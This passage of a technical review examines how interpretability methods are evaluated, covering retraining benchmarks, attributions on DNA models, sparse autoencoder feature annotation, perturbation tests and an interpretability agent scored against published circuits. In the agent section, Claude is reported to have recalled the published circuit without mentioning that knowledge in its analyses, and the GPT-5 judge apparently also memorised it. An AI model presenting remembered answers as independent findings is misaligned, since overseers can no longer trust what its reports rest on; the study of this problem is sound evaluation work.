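Sara Hooker and three colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The tester removes the highest-ranked inputs from every training and test example, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on masked inputs, unfamiliarity with them does not lower its accuracy. If its accuracy falls more than it does after random removal, the removed inputs carried information that the rest did not. In their tests on image classifiers, many popular methods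 did no better than random removal.

This test is flawed because it measures a different network. When two molecular fragments always occur together, the new network can switch to the one that the original ignored. Accuracy then stays the same, and a method that correctly marked the fragment the original used gets no credit. The test therefore measures which fragments are informative in the data more than which ones the original network used.

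It can also penalise a faithful method when the original network ignores something that predicts the label, such as a DNA pattern. The method correctly leaves the pattern unmarked, but the new network may find it and do well, which the tester would count against the method.

The pattern of removed positions can reveal a sequence's class. Suppose a method marks six adjacent bases in sequences that a protein binds and six scattered bases in the others. After those bases are removed, a new network can tell the classes apart from the pattern of gaps alone. Its accuracy stays high, even though the method may have found the right six bases.

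Retraining is therefore useful for finding which inputs carry information that nothing else in the data can replace. Auditing a particular network still requires editing that network's inputs, preferably in ways that keep them realistic.

### Attributions and binding sites

Genomics has a more independent answer key. Transcription factors are proteins that regulate genes by attaching to DNA, and many recognise a short pattern called a motif. Laboratory experiments can find where in the genome a factor attaches, so a tester can check whether a method highlights the right bases.

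Few researchers go that far. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers found by keyword search. They reported that 86% of the papers used a single interpretability method, nearly half judged the results by eye, and under 3% checked them in a laboratory. Most showed one to three successful examples. One of the researchers checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with the language model 98% of the time.

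They then ran a systematic test of their own. They fine-tuned three DNA models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3), to predict whether each of five transcription factors binds a stretch of DNA. On each model they compared five methods:

- integrated gradients
- DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input
- in silico mutagenesis, which changes one base at a time and records the effect on the output
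- LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input
- the categorical Jacobian, which measures how a change at one position affects the model's predictions at others.

The methods often disagreed, and no pair had an average rank correlation above 0.37. Zhou and colleagues also compared each method's 20 highest-ranked positions, dividing the number that two methods share by the number that at least one of them picks. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed most, with a score of 0.494. This means they shared about 13 of their top 20 positions, since sharing 13 gives $13/27\approx0.48$, although Zhou and colleagues describe the score as agreement on fewer than half of the positions. Some disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. Some of the networks also predicted too poorly to leave much to explain, such as DNABERT-2, which was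 right only 59% of the time on the factor MAX.

In the deletion test, in silico mutagenesis produced the fastest drop for the factor CTCF on NTv3. Mutagenesis has an advantage here because it ranks positions the same way the test scores them, by altering the input and recording the output. Integrated gradients had the best average deletion scores for most of the factors.

For SP1 and TBP, every method's deletion score was close to 1, the worst possible value. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that no method reliably found what drives the predictions. But the scores would also be poor if the network relied on evidence spread over the whole sequence, such as the proportion of G and C, because then no short list of positions would matter much. They could also be poor if the network predicts "binds" for a sequence full of Ns. Masking positions in random order would give a useful comparison,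 because if even the best method does no better than that, there may be no small set of important positions to find. Zhou and colleagues recommend this comparison to others but report results only for the five methods.

### Did the methods fail, or the networks?

For the comparison with biology, they took known motif positions from UniBind, a public database. In each sequence, they found the motif-length window with the highest total attribution and measured how much of the motif it covered. The table gives the results for NTv3. The share of sequences with a known motif is calculated from the dataset sizes they report.

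| Factor | Sequences with a known motif | NTv3 accuracy | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 41% | 95% | above 0.5 |
| GATA1 | 35% | 94% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| MAX | 26% | 89% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 11% | 87% | near 0 |
| TBP | 5% | 85% | near 0 |

CTCF has a long, distinctive motif, and all five methods found it reasonably often. SP1 tends to bind regions rich in G and C, and TBP regions rich in A and T. Zhou and colleagues chose SP1 and TBP to see whether the methods could distinguish a motif from its surroundings. They conclude that background composition confounds the explanations.

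The networks may be responsible, judging by the first column of numbers. If about half the sequences in each dataset are bound, only about a tenth of the TBP sequences labelled "binds" contain a motif recorded in UniBind, compared with more than 80% for CTCF. The database may have missed some sites, and a factor can attach to DNA indirectly, through another protein. In either case, a network trained on these labels may well learn base composition, because that signal is present in far more of the positive examples. An attribution method that ignored the motif would then be describing the network correctly.

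A tester can find out by scrambling the motif. Rearranging its bases destroys the pattern but keeps the sequence's composition the same, and the result is still valid DNA. As a control, the tester scrambles another stretch of the same length.

| | Method highlights the motif | Method highlights something else |
|---|---|---|
| Output falls when the motif is scrambled | Method and network both look right | Method misses something the network uses |
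| Output stays the same | Method credits something the network doesn't need | Network has not learned to rely on the motif |

If the sequence contains several copies of the motif, the tester has to scramble all of them, because one copy may be enough for the prediction. Scrambling tests whether the network needs the motif in a given sequence. Nagai and colleagues describe a complementary test of whether the motif is enough to raise the prediction by itself, in which researchers insert it into many randomised sequences and average the change in the output. These experiments are direct evidence of what the network computes, but they don't show whether a real cell would respond in the same way.

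The overlap scores also need a baseline. A randomly placed 10-base window covers on average about 5% of a 10-base motif in a 200-base sequence, so an overlap of 0.2 to 0.4 would be well above chance. But Zhou and colleagues centred each sequence on the strongest point of the binding signal, and motifs tend to lie near that point. A scorer that ignores the network and always picks the middle might therefore do well on CTCF. Someone needs to run that scorer to find out how much of the good result comes from the methods.

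### Matching features to databases

Researchers who train an SAE on a biological model usually name its features by comparing them with a database. Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a small version of HyenaDNA and compared the features with known motifs on human chromosome 14. Some features were active on a single type of base, such as cytosine, much like the single-token features of language models. Others matched the motifs of particular transcription factors with fairly high precision, meaning the motif was usually present where the feature was active.

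With so many features, some matches will be due to chance. Comparing 8,192 features with 500 motifs gives about 4.1 million pairs. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 205,000 matches even if no feature were related to any motif. Guan and colleagues report neither a correction for the number of comparisons nor the best match from a randomised model, so it is hard to say how impressive their best features are.

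The labels are uncertain too. *BaGGLS* (Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues, 2025) notes that when software scans DNA for hundreds of known motifs, many of the motifs produce spurious matches. A feature can also match a motif only because it recognises a long repeated stretch of the genome that contains the motif.

The usual correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

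$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and accepts the first $k$ matches. With $\alpha=0.05$ and the five p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.3, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts three matches. Without the correction, the researcher would have accepted four. Under standard conditions, at most 5% of the accepted matches are false on average.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) used this correction in a much larger study. He trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The Geneformer SAEs had 82,525 active features. For each feature, he took the 20 genes on which it was most active and checked whether they overlapped with gene lists in five databases more than random genes would. Of the Geneformer features,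 52.4% matched at least one list, compared with 31.0% of the scGPT features.

Chance cannot explain most of these matches, given the correction. But the test compares each feature with random genes, which is a low standard. Genes that work together also tend to be active in the same cells, so grouping genes whose activity rises and falls together in the raw data would produce many matches without Geneformer. To show that the model has organised this knowledge, a researcher would run the same annotation on such groups and on an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model.

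A person who names a feature from its matches also has to choose among them. The Geneformer features have 336,067 significant matches in all, an average of almost eight for each feature that has any.

Database matching has a similar problem when researchers use attribution scores to discover motifs. They cluster the highlighted stretches of many sequences into patterns and compare these with known motifs. Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) report in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* that MoDISco, a standard tool for this, found many duplicates and many patterns that matched no relevant motif. They were promoting a rival method, a network designed so that its motifs can be read from its weights. An unmatched pattern could be noise from the attribution method, a shortcut the network learned or a motif that biologists haven't discovered yet, and researchers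 can't tell which from the database.

Researchers have found SAE features in protein models that correspond to aspects of protein structure and function. But Nagai and colleagues caution that SAE features in biological models often capture a fragment of a concept or a mixture of several. They recommend virtual experiments as a more direct test than overlap with annotations.

### Predicting what happens when a gene is silenced

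An experiment is a harder test than a database because its result can contradict the explanation. Suppose a transcription factor and an enzyme are both active in dividing cells. A feature that responds to both will match the database's "cell division" list, whether or not the factor controls the enzyme. If a researcher claims that the feature represents this control, silencing the factor should lower the enzyme's activity, and an experiment can check whether it does.

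Kendiukhov used data from such experiments, in which biologists had silenced genes one at a time in cells from a human leukaemia line. He selected 100 of these genes, including 48 transcription factors whose targets are listed in TRRUST, a database of regulatory relationships. He gave Geneformer the measurements from 20 cells for each silenced gene and checked which SAE features changed compared with untreated cells.

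Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes. But the changed features matched the known targets of only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, and 48 tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 2.4 matches by chance on average. Geneformer's features reflect that the cell has changed, but they show little about which genes the silenced factor controls.

Kendiukhov thought the SAE might be at fault because he had trained it on only one type of cell, so he trained another on a mixture that also included immune, kidney and lung cells. The number of matching factors rose from 3 to 5, but none of the original 3 was among the 5, as one would expect if the matches were mostly luck. He concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer.

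That goes further than the control allows. The second SAE had different training data but the same design, so any weakness in the design would affect both. The answer key could also be at fault, because TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true relationships, and some of them may not operate in leukaemia cells. A researcher can check the key without Geneformer by testing whether silencing a factor changes the measured activity of its listed targets. If it doesn't, no model or SAE could pass this test. If it does, the researcher can train a probe on Geneformer's activations to look for the same signal. If the probe finds it, that would point to the SAE as the cause of the failure.

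He also tested the features by removing 50 well-annotated ones from Geneformer, one at a time. The output typically changed 2.4 times as much for genes on the feature's matched list as for other genes. This is less surprising than it sounds, because removing a feature directly affects only the genes on which it was active, and those genes had determined its match. A fairer comparison would use unlisted genes on which the feature was equally active.

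### A simulated cell that separates the two failures

The checks suggested for Geneformer are easier when the tester knows the true regulatory network. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated cells with 128 genes and a regulatory network they built themselves. They trained scGPT, with an added prediction module, to predict how the cells respond when one gene is perturbed. They could then compare the true network with the simulated data, the model's predictions and the attributions.

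In their simulation, a matrix $A$ records how strongly each gene influences each other gene, and a vector $\gamma$ describes the perturbation. The direct effects and the eventual total effects are

$$d=A\gamma,\qquad t=-A^{-1}\gamma.$$

Suppose gene 1 activates gene 2, gene 2 activates gene 3, and each gene's activity decays at the same rate as it is produced. Lowering gene 1's activity by one unit eventually lowers the activity of genes 2 and 3 by one unit each, although gene 1 directly controls only gene 2. So even perfect data on how a cell responds include indirect targets as well as direct ones.

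The simulated data agreed with the true network much better than the model's predictions did. Attributions to the perturbation input agreed with the network about as well as the predictions did, so most of the information about the network was lost between the data and the model. The model was also inaccurate. Over all genes, its error was larger than that of a baseline that always predicts the average perturbed cell. An attribution method that describes an inaccurate model cannot be expected to recover the true network, so the low score does not count against the method.

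After 5 of the 20 passes through the data, the model's attributions already matched the known connections better than untrained models' attributions did, but its predictions were still no better than those of untrained models. The model seems to have picked up some regulatory information before it could use that information to predict well.

The simulation also showed that weak controls can make a method look successful when it isn't. Biologists know only some of the connections in real cells, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the test as if they knew only which of the six most strongly affected genes were direct targets. The attributions clearly beat two random controls, one with randomly chosen targets and one with shuffled perturbations. But they had no advantage over a stricter control, which used rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections.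 The attributions had identified genes that respond strongly, but not which of these the perturbed gene controls directly.

For laboratory follow-up, Zhou and colleagues advise randomly sampling claims across the whole range of scores and registering the selection in advance. Testing only the highest-scoring claims shows how often those are right, but not what the method misses.

### Published circuits as the answer key

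Researchers who explain language models have no equivalent of a binding experiment, but they can use earlier papers as the answer key. If experts have already worked out what each part of a circuit does, a tester can check whether an automated system reaches the same conclusions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built such a system and examined what its score meant.

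The study used six published analyses of circuits, each containing 8 to 64 attention heads. Two concern completing a sentence with the right name, in different models. The others concern comparing years, completing acronyms, naming an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 received the list of components in each circuit and had to find out what each one does. It could patch activations, see which words a head attends to, and apply the logit lens. It ran about 14 queries per component, then grouped components with similar functions. A second system received a fixed set of results and had to answer in a single response.

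Both systems agreed with the experts fairly often, and the agent did no better overall than the system that ran no experiments of its own. The score depends only on final answers, so the agent gets no credit for testing its ideas on new sentences.

The human answers were sometimes doubtful. One paper had described an attention head in the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary passages, and the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the paper.

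Another problem is that Claude may remember the published answer. When the team asked what it knew about the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, Claude listed specific heads and their functions without running any experiments. It never mentioned this knowledge while analysing the circuit, and its explanations mostly avoided the paper's terminology, so a reader of its reports would not have noticed that it remembered the circuit. For the box-tracking task, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one even though it showed no sign of remembering the paper.

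To see how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy barely changed until scrambled results made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so memory alone cannot explain the score. At lower noise levels, the systems may have recognised the pattern despite the noise or relied on memory. Swapping the results of two heads would be more informative, because a system relying on memory would answer according to the head's number, while one relying on evidence would answer according to the results. Zhang and Li's reversed gene data worked on the same principle.

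The scoring is generous. The judge, GPT-5, had to match each explanation to the closest of the two to seven published descriptions for each circuit, without deciding whether the explanation was correct. With two descriptions, random matching is right half the time. A vague explanation can therefore earn full marks if it is slightly closer to the right description than to the others. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised the name-completion circuit, so it might pick the intended answer from a few familiar words. The score would be more meaningful if the judge could answer "none of these" and the test included some false explanations to see whether it rejects them.

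### Swapping heads instead of comparing papers

As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it passes on. The team exchanged each set separately and measured how far the model's predictions for the next word moved. With $J$ for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the distance between two heads is

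$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{J_{\text{where}}}+\sqrt{J_{\text{what}}}\Big).$$

They then calculated how well a system's groups fit these distances. A head's *silhouette score* is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.4$ scores 0.75, and a negative score means the head would fit better in another group. The table gives the average silhouette scores for the five circuits they tested this way. The last column is the rank correlation between the silhouette score and agreement with the published groups, across repeated runs of the two systems.

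| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups beat random ones every time, so the distances reflect something about what the heads do. But even those groups score close to zero for coloured objects. Either the experts grouped those heads badly, or exchanging weights is a poor test of shared function there. For instance, two heads in different layers receive different inputs, so they could do the same job and still not be interchangeable. Two heads that barely affect the output would also look alike, whatever they do.

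The test also doesn't check the explanations, because it uses only the groups. An agent could group the right heads, describe their function wrongly and get the same score as one that described it correctly. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and do not claim that it solves all the problems they found.

A tester can still check a description by its predictions. If an agent claims that a head copies the name that appears only once in a sentence, the agent should be able to predict where the head will attend in new sentences and how the answer will change when the tester patches the head's activation. The tester could also give the agent newly trained networks that it could not have read about, with planted circuits like those in InterpBench.
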